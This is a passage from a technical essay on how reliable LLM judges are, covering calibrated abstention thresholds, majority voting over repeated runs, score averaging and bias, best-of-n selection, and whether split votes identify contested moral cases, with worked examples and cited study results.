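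Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the risk of choosing a bad one from growing with the number tested. The method can end up with a threshold that allows too many errors only if the first such threshold on its list passes the test, and the probability of that is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with most people on at least a share 1 − α of the cases it accepts.

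Jung and colleagues pass the cases a judge leaves undecided to a stronger judge with its own threshold, calibrated only on the cases that earlier judges left. Their main experiments used Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge got a third of δ, so that the chance of any of the three exceeding the error limit stayed within δ.

The test used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations with human preferences, and set a target of 85% agreement with δ = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases, the method reached the target in 91.0% of trials and gave a verdict on 63.2% of the cases. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value and accepting every judgment above 0.85 reached the target in only 0.1% of trials. Choosing a threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, reached it in 54.4% of trials with GPT-4.

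The same test would work if the confidence were simply the agreement across repeated runs. The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence measure, but the judge abstains more often. With a 90% target, the invented judge whose unanimous verdicts are right 80% of the time would nearly always have to abstain on every case.

The guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a group, so a judge could meet a 90% target by being right on 98% of easy comparisons and 60% of moral ones, if the moral ones were rare enough. The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, whose preferences may be mistaken or reflect something other than accuracy. In one example from Jung and colleagues, the judge and all the annotators preferred an answer that called the inventor Nikola Tesla "she", so the verdict counted as right.

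### Newer methods

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that agreement with people doesn't always rise with the confidence from simulated annotators. Jung and colleagues had assumed that it nearly always does. Jin and colleagues regard this as a weakness in the guarantee, but it seems to threaten coverage more than validity. The argument about the first bad threshold requires only that thresholds be tested in a fixed order. But if many errors have high confidence, the test stops early and the judge abstains on cases it could have decided correctly.

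To address this, they learn the confidence from human labels. They run the judge with many different sets of examples in the prompt and train a small neural network to give higher confidence to verdicts that match the labels than to verdicts that don't. They report that this improves the ranking and meets the target more often. It can take a lot of compute, because the judge must run with every set of examples on each new case. Five people with five examples each would give 155 sets.

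Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, run the judge only twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the two probabilities that it prefers a given answer. The closer the average is to 0.5, the less confident the judge. They report that this measure of confidence ranked verdicts better than simulated annotators did on two small Qwen judges. It also worked better than checking whether the two verdicts agreed, in every combination of judge and dataset in their main comparison.

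They choose the loosest threshold at which the number of errors in the calibration set is at most αn − 1. In the invented table, the threshold of 0.75 qualifies because it gives 25 errors, fewer than 0.10 × 300 − 1 = 29. The method can therefore accept more cases than Jung and colleagues' method, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to too many errors. With a limit of 10%, the average error rate in their tests was 9.7% to 9.9%. An average so close to the limit suggests that many trials exceeded it.

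In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the same researchers, a judge that isn't confident about a factual answer searches the web for evidence and tries again before it can abstain, with a second threshold for the new verdict. They point out that consistency over repeated queries is only a heuristic, because a threshold chosen by hand gives no guarantee about the error rate.

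The paper's main procedure has a related problem because it searches all pairs of thresholds for the one that accepts the most cases while keeping the upper bound below α. The bound is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but a search over thousands of pairs is likely to find some that look good by luck. The paper therefore also reports a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 100 candidates for each threshold and δ = 0.05, each pair would have to pass at a level of 0.000005.

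### When the cases change

All these guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble the cases the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues assume that both sets of cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. *SCOPE* requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition, which means that shuffling all the cases together would not change their joint probability.

A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. Suppose 90% of the accepted cases are everyday questions with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are moral dilemmas with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 8.5%, within a limit of 10%. If moral dilemmas come to make up half of the accepted cases, the error rate rises to 22.5%, although neither the judge nor the threshold has changed. The confidence scores might not reveal the problem, because the judge could be as consistent on the dilemmas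 as before.

Jung and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. At a target of 85%, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of trials, although it accepted 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. This is encouraging for anyone evaluating a new chatbot. But both groups of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on a new subject or with different users.

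A threshold also loses its guarantee when the judge changes, because a new model version, temperature or prompt can alter both its confidence and its errors. Using the judge's ratings to train another model changes the cases too, because training favours answers that the judge rates highly, including any it consistently overrates. Repeated runs may agree strongly on those errors. Anyone who relies on a threshold should therefore keep having people label a random sample of the accepted cases, because repeated runs alone can't show that the error rate has risen.

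## What does a majority vote over samples repair, and what does it leave wrong?

A majority vote over repeated runs corrects errors that a judge makes occasionally, but it reinforces errors that the judge makes in most runs. Averaging repeated scores similarly removes random scatter but leaves a harsh judge just as harsh. In experiments, the effect of voting ranged from a loss of nearly four percentage points to a gain of nearly five.

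### The majority formula

Let q be the chance that one run of the judge is right on a particular case. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of runs k, the majority is right with probability

P_k(q) = Σ_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k−j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k runs are right. For three runs this is q³ + 3q²(1 − q), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. With q = 0.6, a single run is right 60% of the time, a vote of three 65% and a vote of eleven 75%. Reaching 95% takes about 65 runs.

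With q = 0.4, voting has the opposite effect, and accuracy falls from 40% to 35% and then 25%. Suppose a safety judge stops one harmful reply in 60% of runs and another in 40%. Replacing a single run with a majority vote over eleven runs will stop the first reply more often, but it will let the second through 75% of the time instead of 60%.

The vote is more repeatable than a single run in both cases. On the second reply, two single runs disagree 48% of the time and two votes of eleven disagree 37% of the time, even though the vote is less accurate than a single run. Yagubyan finds that eleven runs usually recover a judge's 50-run majority, but this too shows only repeatability, because that majority may be wrong.

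With more than two possible labels, the effect of voting on accuracy can depend on how ties are settled. Suppose each run has a 0.4 probability of giving the right label and a 0.3 probability of giving each of two wrong ones. With three runs, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35% if a three-way split counts as an error, but raises it to 42% if a random draw settles the split. With many runs, the most common label will nearly always be the right one, even though most runs are wrong.

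### Condorcet's conditions

The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is right, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that the voters' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

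Separate calls to a judge on the same case usually meet the independence condition, since q is fixed and the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next. But q differs between cases, and on some it is below one half. A judge that is right in 78% of runs overall can still be wrong in most runs on a fifth of the cases.

Over the whole set of cases, errors in repeated runs on the same case are therefore correlated. Suppose q, the probability that a run is correct, is 0.9 on 80% of cases and 0.3 on the other 20%. A randomly chosen run is wrong 22% of the time. But if one run on a case is wrong, a second run on that case is wrong 48% of the time, because the first error makes it more likely that the case is one of the hard ones. Nine runs of one judge are more like one juror who decides nine times, forgetting each decision, than like nine different jurors.

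The table shows how accurate a vote would be on this mix of cases.

| Cases | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% with q = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 20% with q = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 | 0 |
| All cases | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Adding runs to the vote raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. The easy cases improve quickly, but after five runs they have almost no errors left. Accuracy on the hard cases keeps falling until the judge is wrong on all of them. If q had been 0.78 on every case, a single run would have been just as accurate, but a vote over nine runs would have raised accuracy to 97%.

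### Predicting the gain from two runs

Nobody knows q for each case in advance, and estimating it well takes many runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two runs per case, on a set of cases with known answers, are enough to put limits on what voting can achieve.

The method needs only μ, the share of single runs that are right, and ν, the share of cases on which both runs are right. On a given case, two runs are both right with probability q², so ν estimates the average of q². The accuracy of a three-run vote is the average of 3q² − 2q³. Two runs don't reveal the average of q³, but μ and ν limit how large or small it can be. The accuracy of the vote must therefore lie between

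lowest = ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ)

highest = 3ν − 2ν² / μ

Suppose a company runs its judge twice on each of 1,000 cases with the mix above. It should find about 666 cases with two right verdicts, 228 with one and 106 with none, so μ = 0.78 and ν = 0.666. The formulas then put the accuracy of a majority vote of three samples between 78.4% and 86.1%. The true figure for this mix is 82.1%.

Liu also derives a test from the lower limit. Voting three times is certain to help if cases with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as cases with none. Here 228 cases have exactly one right verdict and 106 have none, so the test is narrowly met (228 > 212). But a margin of 16 cases could easily be luck in a sample of 1,000, so Liu widens the limits to allow for sampling error.

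Two runs give much less information about large votes. In the example, Liu's limits for an unlimited number of runs are 58% and 100%. The result then depends only on how many cases have a q above one half, and many different distributions of q fit the same two numbers.

Liu shows that, with two possible verdicts, a vote of three can't raise or lower accuracy by more than half the flip rate, which is the rate at which two runs disagree. This limit can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. A similar limit applies to larger votes. On any one case, a vote over unlimited runs changes the chance of being right from q to 0 or 1, and this change never exceeds the case's flip rate. Voting can therefore raise or lower overall accuracy by at most the mean flip rate, so it can barely help a judge whose verdicts rarely change.

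Liu tested the method with three small open-weight models on two yes-or-no tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings at a temperature of 2, the limits showed that three votes would add at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points. A third run on some of the cases gave gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. For Qwen2.5 7B at a temperature of 0.2, two runs disagreed on only about 0.6% of cases in one task, and the limits ruled out a gain of half a point or more from three or five votes.

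A large gain from voting can mean that the judge was noisy. When Liu raised Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2 on the duplicate questions, the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points, but the accuracy of a single run fell. Voting can also change which judge is best. With one run, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2, but with five votes each it was 1.04 points more accurate. Anyone who plans to use votes should therefore compare judges with the same number of votes.

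### Votes on requirements

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on a demanding task. The judge had to decide whether a long research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met one stated requirement, such as writing to the user in Chinese. People supplied the correct answers. Six judges evaluated a fifth of the benchmark nine times at temperature 1.

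On the research reports, a majority vote over nine runs raised the judges' balanced accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. The effects were larger on the coding records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy compared with a single run, averaged over four types of requirement.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
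| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B showed a small gain and then a loss, as in the invented example. To explain this, Peng and colleagues divided the coding requirements by how often the model's nine runs were right. On 80.2% of the requirements, most runs were right, and voting soon brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, most runs were wrong. On these, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5%, a vote of five 4.4% and a vote of nine never.

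The zero at nine votes follows from the method, because Peng and colleagues sorted the requirements by the same nine runs that made up the vote. If most of a requirement's runs were wrong, the majority of nine had to be wrong too. By chance, the lower group will also include some requirements that the judge gets right slightly more than half the time. The steady fall from one vote to seven still matches what the formula predicts for q below one half.

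The loss of 3.6 points may come from very few verdicts. Only 17% of the coding requirements in the full benchmark are unmet. At that rate, the part used for voting would have about 29 unmet requirements, or roughly seven of each type. Balanced accuracy gives the unmet requirements half of the weight, so changing the verdict on one of them can move the score by nearly two points. Plain accuracy, calculated from the two groups, fell only from 80.4% with seven votes to 80.2% with nine. The other judges' gains may also come from very few verdicts.

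Some of the judge's repeated errors may be errors in the labels. Two groups of annotators worked independently and agreed on 90.4% of the requirements, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest. If a label is wrong, a judge that correctly contradicts it in all nine samples is scored as making the same mistake nine times.

A vote among different judges might correct some errors that a single judge makes consistently. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the most accurate judges in their main test. On average, the judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. However, the voting experiment only combined runs of the same judge.

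### Votes on contracts and pictures

Voting made almost no difference in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which four systems decided whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Three were language models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). The fourth, Jev, answers multiple-choice questions about a document.

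For 30 contracts, Zhang and colleagues sent the same request twelve times and calculated the accuracy of a majority vote over every possible set of three answers. Compared with a single run, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Gemini gave the same answer all twelve times on every contract, so voting couldn't change its verdicts. On 93 further contracts, each vote combined the answers to three differently arranged requests, and the changes ranged from −1.02 to +0.36 points. Every confidence interval included zero. There were too few contracts to rule out a modest gain or loss, and three runs cost three times as much as one.

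Many of the errors recurred in every run, so voting could not correct them. On 17 of the 93 contracts, Jev gave the same wrong label all twelve times, and these contracts accounted for 74% of its wrong or invalid answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on only six contracts, which accounted for 42% of its wrong or invalid answers. Voting corrected some of the remaining errors, but it also overruled right answers that appeared in only a minority of runs. Zhang and colleagues counted three-way splits as errors, which would also have lowered the results slightly.

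The results are better for MR. Judge, a pair of small models trained to reason about several answers to a question about an image and pick the best one. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested them on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and sampled the votes at a temperature of 0.9.

| Judge | 1 run | 5 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR. Judge 3B | 72.2% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
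| MR. Judge 7B | 75.5% | 77.1% | 79.5% |

These gains of about four points are larger than the 1.2 to 2.5 points that Haldar and Hockenmaier found with three votes. Small judges at a high temperature probably make many random errors, the kind that voting repairs. Even so, most errors remained. If the larger model had been right with probability 0.755 on every pair, five votes would have reached 90% and ten votes 95%.

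The larger model also gained more from the second five runs than from the first five. But under the formula, for any case with q above one half, each further pair of runs adds less than the pair before. A particular mix of cases could produce this result, but chance is a simpler explanation. The tenth run should add nothing, because a vote of ten with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a vote of nine.

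Voting produced a smaller gain in speech recognition. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge decided whether a transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. The correlation between its verdicts and human ratings rose from 0.8543 with one round of voting to 0.8628 with three. Five or seven rounds brought no further overall improvement. The test had only 120 utterances, so a difference this small is weak evidence, but it fits the other studies, in which most of the benefit came from the first few votes.

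### Averaging scores

Scores often have no majority. In the invented results used earlier, the daughter's lie to her dying father received a 7, a 3 and a 5 in three runs. The usual solution is to average them.

If a judge's scores for a case have a standard deviation σ, and their long-run average differs from the right score by a bias b, the expected squared error of an average over k runs is

b² + σ² / k

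Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose most informed people would give the daughter's lie a 7, while the judge's scores scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The typical error is 2.3 points for one run, 2.04 for the average of nine and 2 for an unlimited number. The average of nine would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 5.8, so anyone who took that interval as the likely range of the right score would wrongly conclude that 7 was unlikely.

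Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this combination of high consistency and large bias in a preregistered audit of essay grading. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times at a temperature of 0.7, on the 0-to-1,000 scale of the national school-leaving exam. Nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs.

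The judges differed greatly in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. This 219-point gap doesn't depend on the quality of the human grades, because both judges scored the same essays. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. These correlations don't reflect the difference in severity, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge lowers every score by the same amount.

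With three runs averaged, the judges' typical error against the human scores was about 191 points. The random variation between runs had a standard deviation of only 43 points, so averaging an unlimited number of runs would have reduced the error only to about 189. Sunkavalli reduced it much more by comparing each judge with human scores on a sample of essays and subtracting the average difference. This correction lowered the error to 167 points with ten essays and 160 with a hundred.

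Much of the error remained after this correction, because the judges also disagreed with the human graders about particular essays. Some of this remaining error may be due to the human scores, which came from online practice platforms. But Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. On three of the four sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the disagreement between the two raters.

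Bias matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on their human scores but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Repeating the runs would mainly have failed the same students more consistently. A correction based on 100 essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. Each new version of a judge also needs a new correction. For example, the average score fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

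### When the highest score wins

If one judge scores every candidate and only the ranking matters, random noise does harm but a constant bias does not. Suppose a company generates 100 replies to a customer, has a judge score each one once, and sends the reply with the highest score. If all 100 are equally good, random noise alone determines which one is sent.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Yagubyan estimated the noise in one judge's scores at about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, so the winner's score would be about 1.5 points too high. If the company averages nine runs for each reply, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 / √9 = 0.2, and the winner's score is about 0.5 points too high. The excess would be smaller near the top of the scale, because no reply can score above 10.

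Noise also leads to worse choices if the replies differ in quality. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the same as the noise. The best of the 100 replies is then about 1.5 points better than the average reply. With one run each, the reply with the highest score is on average only 1.1 points better, although its score is 2.1 points above the average. With nine runs each, the company gets a reply that is on average 1.4 points better, nearly as good as the best one. Averaging can therefore be worth the extra runs here even if it would hardly change the judge's accuracy on single cases.

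Running the judge again on the winning reply and reporting only the new scores corrects the inflated score and takes less compute. The old scores are too high because they determined which reply won, a bias the new scores avoid because they played no part in that choice.

Choosing the highest score also favours candidates that the judge consistently overrates, and new runs can't correct this error. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' lasting disagreements about particular essays had a standard deviation of 59 points, compared with 43 for the variation between runs. If a judge with these typical figures picked the best of 100 equally good essays, the winner's score would be about 183 points too high with one run per essay and 152 with nine. Scoring the winner again with the same judge would reveal only about nine of the 152 points. To find the rest, a person or a different judge would have to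 read the essay.

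## Can a split vote tell a borderline case from a noisy one?

A split vote alone can't show whether a case would also divide people or the judge is just unreliable on it. Some judges split more often on cases that divide people, so a split vote can be a good reason to look at a case again. But votes are often unanimous on contested cases, and they also split on cases people agree on.

### The same vote from different causes

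Suppose a judge runs 50 times on each of three cases, and in each case 25 of the runs find the conduct acceptable.

The daughter lies to her dying father about the shop, and informed people divide on whether that is acceptable.

A woman takes a parcel from her neighbour's doorstep. Nearly everyone would approve if the neighbour had asked her to collect it and disapprove if not, but the description omits this detail. The judge treats the act as requested in half of its runs and as theft in the other half.

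A club's treasurer moves its money between four accounts, and the description lists every transfer. Adding up the figures correctly shows that he kept £300 for himself, but the judge gets the sum right in only half of its runs.

The daughter's case is borderline and the treasurer's is noisy. The parcel case doesn't fit either description neatly, because people might disagree without the missing fact but would agree once they had it.

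The judge can also give the same answer every time on a case that divides people. For example, people might divide evenly on whether it is acceptable for a man to move his mother, who has dementia, into a nursing home although he once promised her that he never would. If the judge calls it acceptable in all 50 runs, someone using split votes to find contested cases would miss this one.

### Why more votes don't settle it

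The argument that votes can't reveal the cause of a split has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Repeated runs of one prompt are independent draws with the same verdict probability p.
2. The number of votes for each verdict therefore contains everything the votes can show about p.
3. Different causes can produce the same p.
4. So no number of votes can show which cause produced a split.

The second premise follows from the first. The probability of any particular series of n verdicts, s of them "acceptable", is

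p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

This depends on how many verdicts were "acceptable" but not on their order. With unlimited runs we would know p exactly, but it would be 0.5 for the daughter, the woman with the parcel and the treasurer.

The first premise can fail. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two patients for one kidney in 14 scenarios, and kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation. A model's tenth answer could therefore depend on its ninth, although the 60 repetitions of the whole series were separate. Runs can also differ because the provider updates the model partway through. In these cases the order of the votes may contain some extra information about the conversation or the provider, but it wouldn't show whether people disagree about the case.

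The three cases show that the third premise is true, but it means only that different causes *can* produce the same p. We therefore can't be certain from a split vote that a case is borderline, however many votes we collect. A split would still be strong evidence that people divide on the case if judges almost never split on cases with a settled answer. How much a split should change our minds depends on how often real judges split on each kind of case.

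### What the written reasons add

A judge that reasons before its verdict produces a chain of thought as well as a vote. In the parcel case, the approving runs might mention a favour for a neighbour and the others a theft. In the treasurer's case, the runs would arrive at different totals. In the daughter's case, they would agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Someone who read ten of these chains of thought could often guess why the votes split. The argument about votes doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the votes.

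However, a judge's runs may split for different reasons than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared the labels and reasons that people and models gave for 500 moral judgments. The models often agreed with the majority of people on the label but put different emphasis on considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and what people deserve.

Models also seem to draw on fewer values than people do. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, sorted the values in people's and models' explanations of moral verdicts into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions. Some of this difference is expected because the human explanations came from many different people. Still, a reader who relies on a model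 judge's reasons could miss considerations that matter to many people.

The length of a judge's reasoning may also help find contested cases on which its verdicts never vary. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a conclusion was, such as that traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of thought for items on which people's ratings were more spread out (a rank correlation of 0.50). The correlation was weaker for the other models, but at least 0.30 for most of them. However, a judge might also reason at length about the treasurer's accounts, so length can't distinguish a contested case from one that is merely difficult.

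The content of the reasoning can be equally ambiguous. Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains of thought and found that 90 considered alternative outcomes. If nearly every chain does this, we can't use it to pick out the contested items. Written reasons are most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, if half the runs assume that the neighbour asked for help, we can add that fact to the description and see whether the split disappears.

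### The cost of measuring a margin

It takes many runs even to measure how close a vote is. Suppose we want to tell a verdict probability of 0.6 from an even split, using the usual 5% significance level and accepting a 20% chance of missing the difference (80% power). The number of runs needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

or roughly 200 runs on a single case. Telling 0.55 from 0.5 takes about 780. To show that a case with p = 0.5 is more evenly split than one with p = 0.6, we would need about 390 runs on each.

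With ten runs, a judge with p = 0.6 would produce a vote significantly different from an even split about 5% of the time. Using 200 runs per case would measure the margins more precisely, but 1,000 cases would then require 200,000 runs, and the results still wouldn't show what caused the margins.

### Do judges split where people do?

The most direct evidence comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each text needed a yes-or-no label, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The three researchers labelled all the texts independently. Seven open-weight models then labelled each text ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows how often a model's label changed at least once.

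| Model | Texts on which the three people agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference was statistically significant for GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, but not for the other four models.

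These rates let us estimate what a split vote is worth. The three people disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts, or 28%. By Bayes' rule, if GPT-OSS changed its label on a text, the chance that people had disagreed about it was

(0.28 × 0.406) / (0.28 × 0.406 + 0.72 × 0.112) ≈ 0.59

So a split vote from GPT-OSS roughly doubles the probability that people disagree. But about four in ten of its split votes were on texts people agreed about, and it gave the same label all ten times to 59% of the texts people disagreed about. When Qwen2.5 14B split, the probability that people disagreed was higher, about 0.70, but it split on only 6% of the texts they disagreed about.

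A panel of three is too small to classify every text correctly. If 30% of informed people would reject a label, a panel of three informed people will still be unanimous 37% of the time. If everyone agrees in principle but each person makes a careless mistake on 5% of texts, the panel will disagree on about 14% of texts. A larger panel might therefore reveal a closer link between disagreement among the models and disagreement among people.

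Other experiments compare the size of the splits, and models usually vary less than people do. Kamath and colleagues ran each model 30 times per item and compared the ratings with those of 25 to 30 people. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than people's on all 210 items, and the other models almost never varied more than people. Raising the temperature didn't reliably make the ratings as varied as people's, because models often began to produce endless random text first.

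The same pattern appears in moral choices. In the kidney scenarios of Dickerson and colleagues, people chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers, while eight models at temperature 1 did so in 0.24% to 6.19% of theirs. Several of these models are old, but newer models' answers don't necessarily vary more. In a preliminary test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an item almost the same rating every time.

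People's answers vary mainly because people differ from one another, while a model's repeated answers all come from the same model, so there is no strong reason to expect the two kinds of variation to be the same size. A person who chooses one patient today may well choose the same patient tomorrow, as Boerstler and colleagues found for most choices. Low spread is therefore not a fault in a model that is supposed to give its own verdict, but it is a problem if someone presents the model's votes as an estimate of how people would divide.

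Russo and colleagues tested whether models' votes split where people's do, using 1,618 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. They ran each model as many times per dilemma as there were human verdicts, about 32 on average, and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the conduct acceptable. Where people split almost evenly, the gap averaged 34 percentage points for the GPT models. A model that divided 84–16 where people divided 50–50 would have a gap this large. The models often gave the same verdict on nearly every run, usually "acceptable".

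Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the gap. With only 32 verdicts each from people and the model, even a model that matched people perfectly would show an average gap of about 10 points on an evenly split dilemma. The models also judged retellings that GPT-4o mini had made more abstract, while people had judged the original posts. If a retelling left out a detail that had divided the commenters, that detail could not split the model's verdicts. A real gap probably still remains, since 34 points is far more than chance would produce.

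### Tests that could separate the causes

Repeating the same prompt won't reveal the cause of a split, so we need other tests. The next table shows how several tests should turn out in each of the three cases if everything works as intended.

| Test | The daughter (people divide) | The parcel (a fact is missing) | The treasurer (the judge errs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a panel of informed people | They divide | They ask for the fact, or divide | They agree |
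| Ask other judges | They may divide | They divide if they assume different facts | Better judges agree |
| Supply the missing fact | No single fact settles it | The split disappears | Nothing is missing |
| Have the judge reason more carefully | No settled answer to reach | It notices the gap | It finds the right total |
| Offer "contested" and "not enough information" as verdicts | "Contested" | "Not enough information" | Neither |

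None of these tests is fully reliable alone. Another test, rewording the case, shows what kind of split the judge has but not always what caused it.

#### Rewordings

Suppose we describe a case in several equivalent ways. Let V be 1 if a run returns "acceptable" and 0 if not, and let p be the verdict probability under a given wording. The variance of a verdict from a randomly chosen wording splits into two parts, as it did earlier for chains of thought:

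Var(V) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is the average sampling noise within a wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. A pooled 50–50 vote can result from very different mixtures of the two.

| Verdict probabilities | Noise within wordings | Variation between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under every wording | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% under half of the wordings, 5% under the other half | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

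We can estimate the two parts with 200 runs, the same number it took to measure one margin, for example by running each of 20 wordings ten times. The observed shares will vary by chance even if the true probabilities are all equal. In the first row, this adds 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 to the variance between wordings, so we should subtract the expected noise before interpreting the result. The correction is small next to 0.2025, so 200 runs are plenty to tell the two rows apart.

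If the wording matters, the next step is to check which wordings lead to which verdict. If the judge approves in 95% of runs when the woman "picks up" the parcel but in only 5% when she "takes" it, the judge is probably inferring the missing fact from the verb. But a judge could approve in 50% of runs under every wording for both the daughter and the treasurer, so this test can't separate a contested case from a hard sum.

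Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of each study's instructions by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition of the topic and the rules for classification. For six of the seven models, labels varied more between versions on texts that people disagreed about. Repeated runs of the same prompt had shown this pattern for only three models. This suggests that changing the prompt is a better way to find contested texts than repeating it, but the comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different measures and different numbers of runs. The 64 versions also differ in content as well as wording, so a model that wasn't given the rules may change its label because the question is vaguer.

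#### A human panel

A panel of people can show that the treasurer's case has a settled answer, but their votes can be ambiguous in much the same way as a judge's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies "indeterminate" rating tasks, in which more than one rating can be correct. A rater who finds both answers reasonable but may give only one has to choose between them somehow.

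Suppose 100 people judge the daughter. If 50 accept only "acceptable" and 50 accept only "unacceptable", the vote is 50–50. The vote will also be about 50–50 if 20 accept only "acceptable", 20 accept only "unacceptable", and the other 60 find both reasonable and choose at random. The first group is deeply divided, while most of the second would be content with either verdict. If those 60 instead chose "unacceptable" four times out of five, to be on the safe side, only 32 people (20 + 12) would vote for "acceptable", although nobody's view had changed.

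Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, careless errors, and the effect of having to choose one answer. They write the distribution of votes as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ gives the shares of people who would consistently endorse each set of answers, E describes how errors change those sets, and F describes how people choose one answer from a set. Votes alone reveal only O. To learn more about θ, an experimenter can ask people to mark every answer they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" option for those who find both reasonable.

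The choice of question can also affect which judge looks best. In a test of five commercial models rating comments for toxicity, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for indeterminacy.

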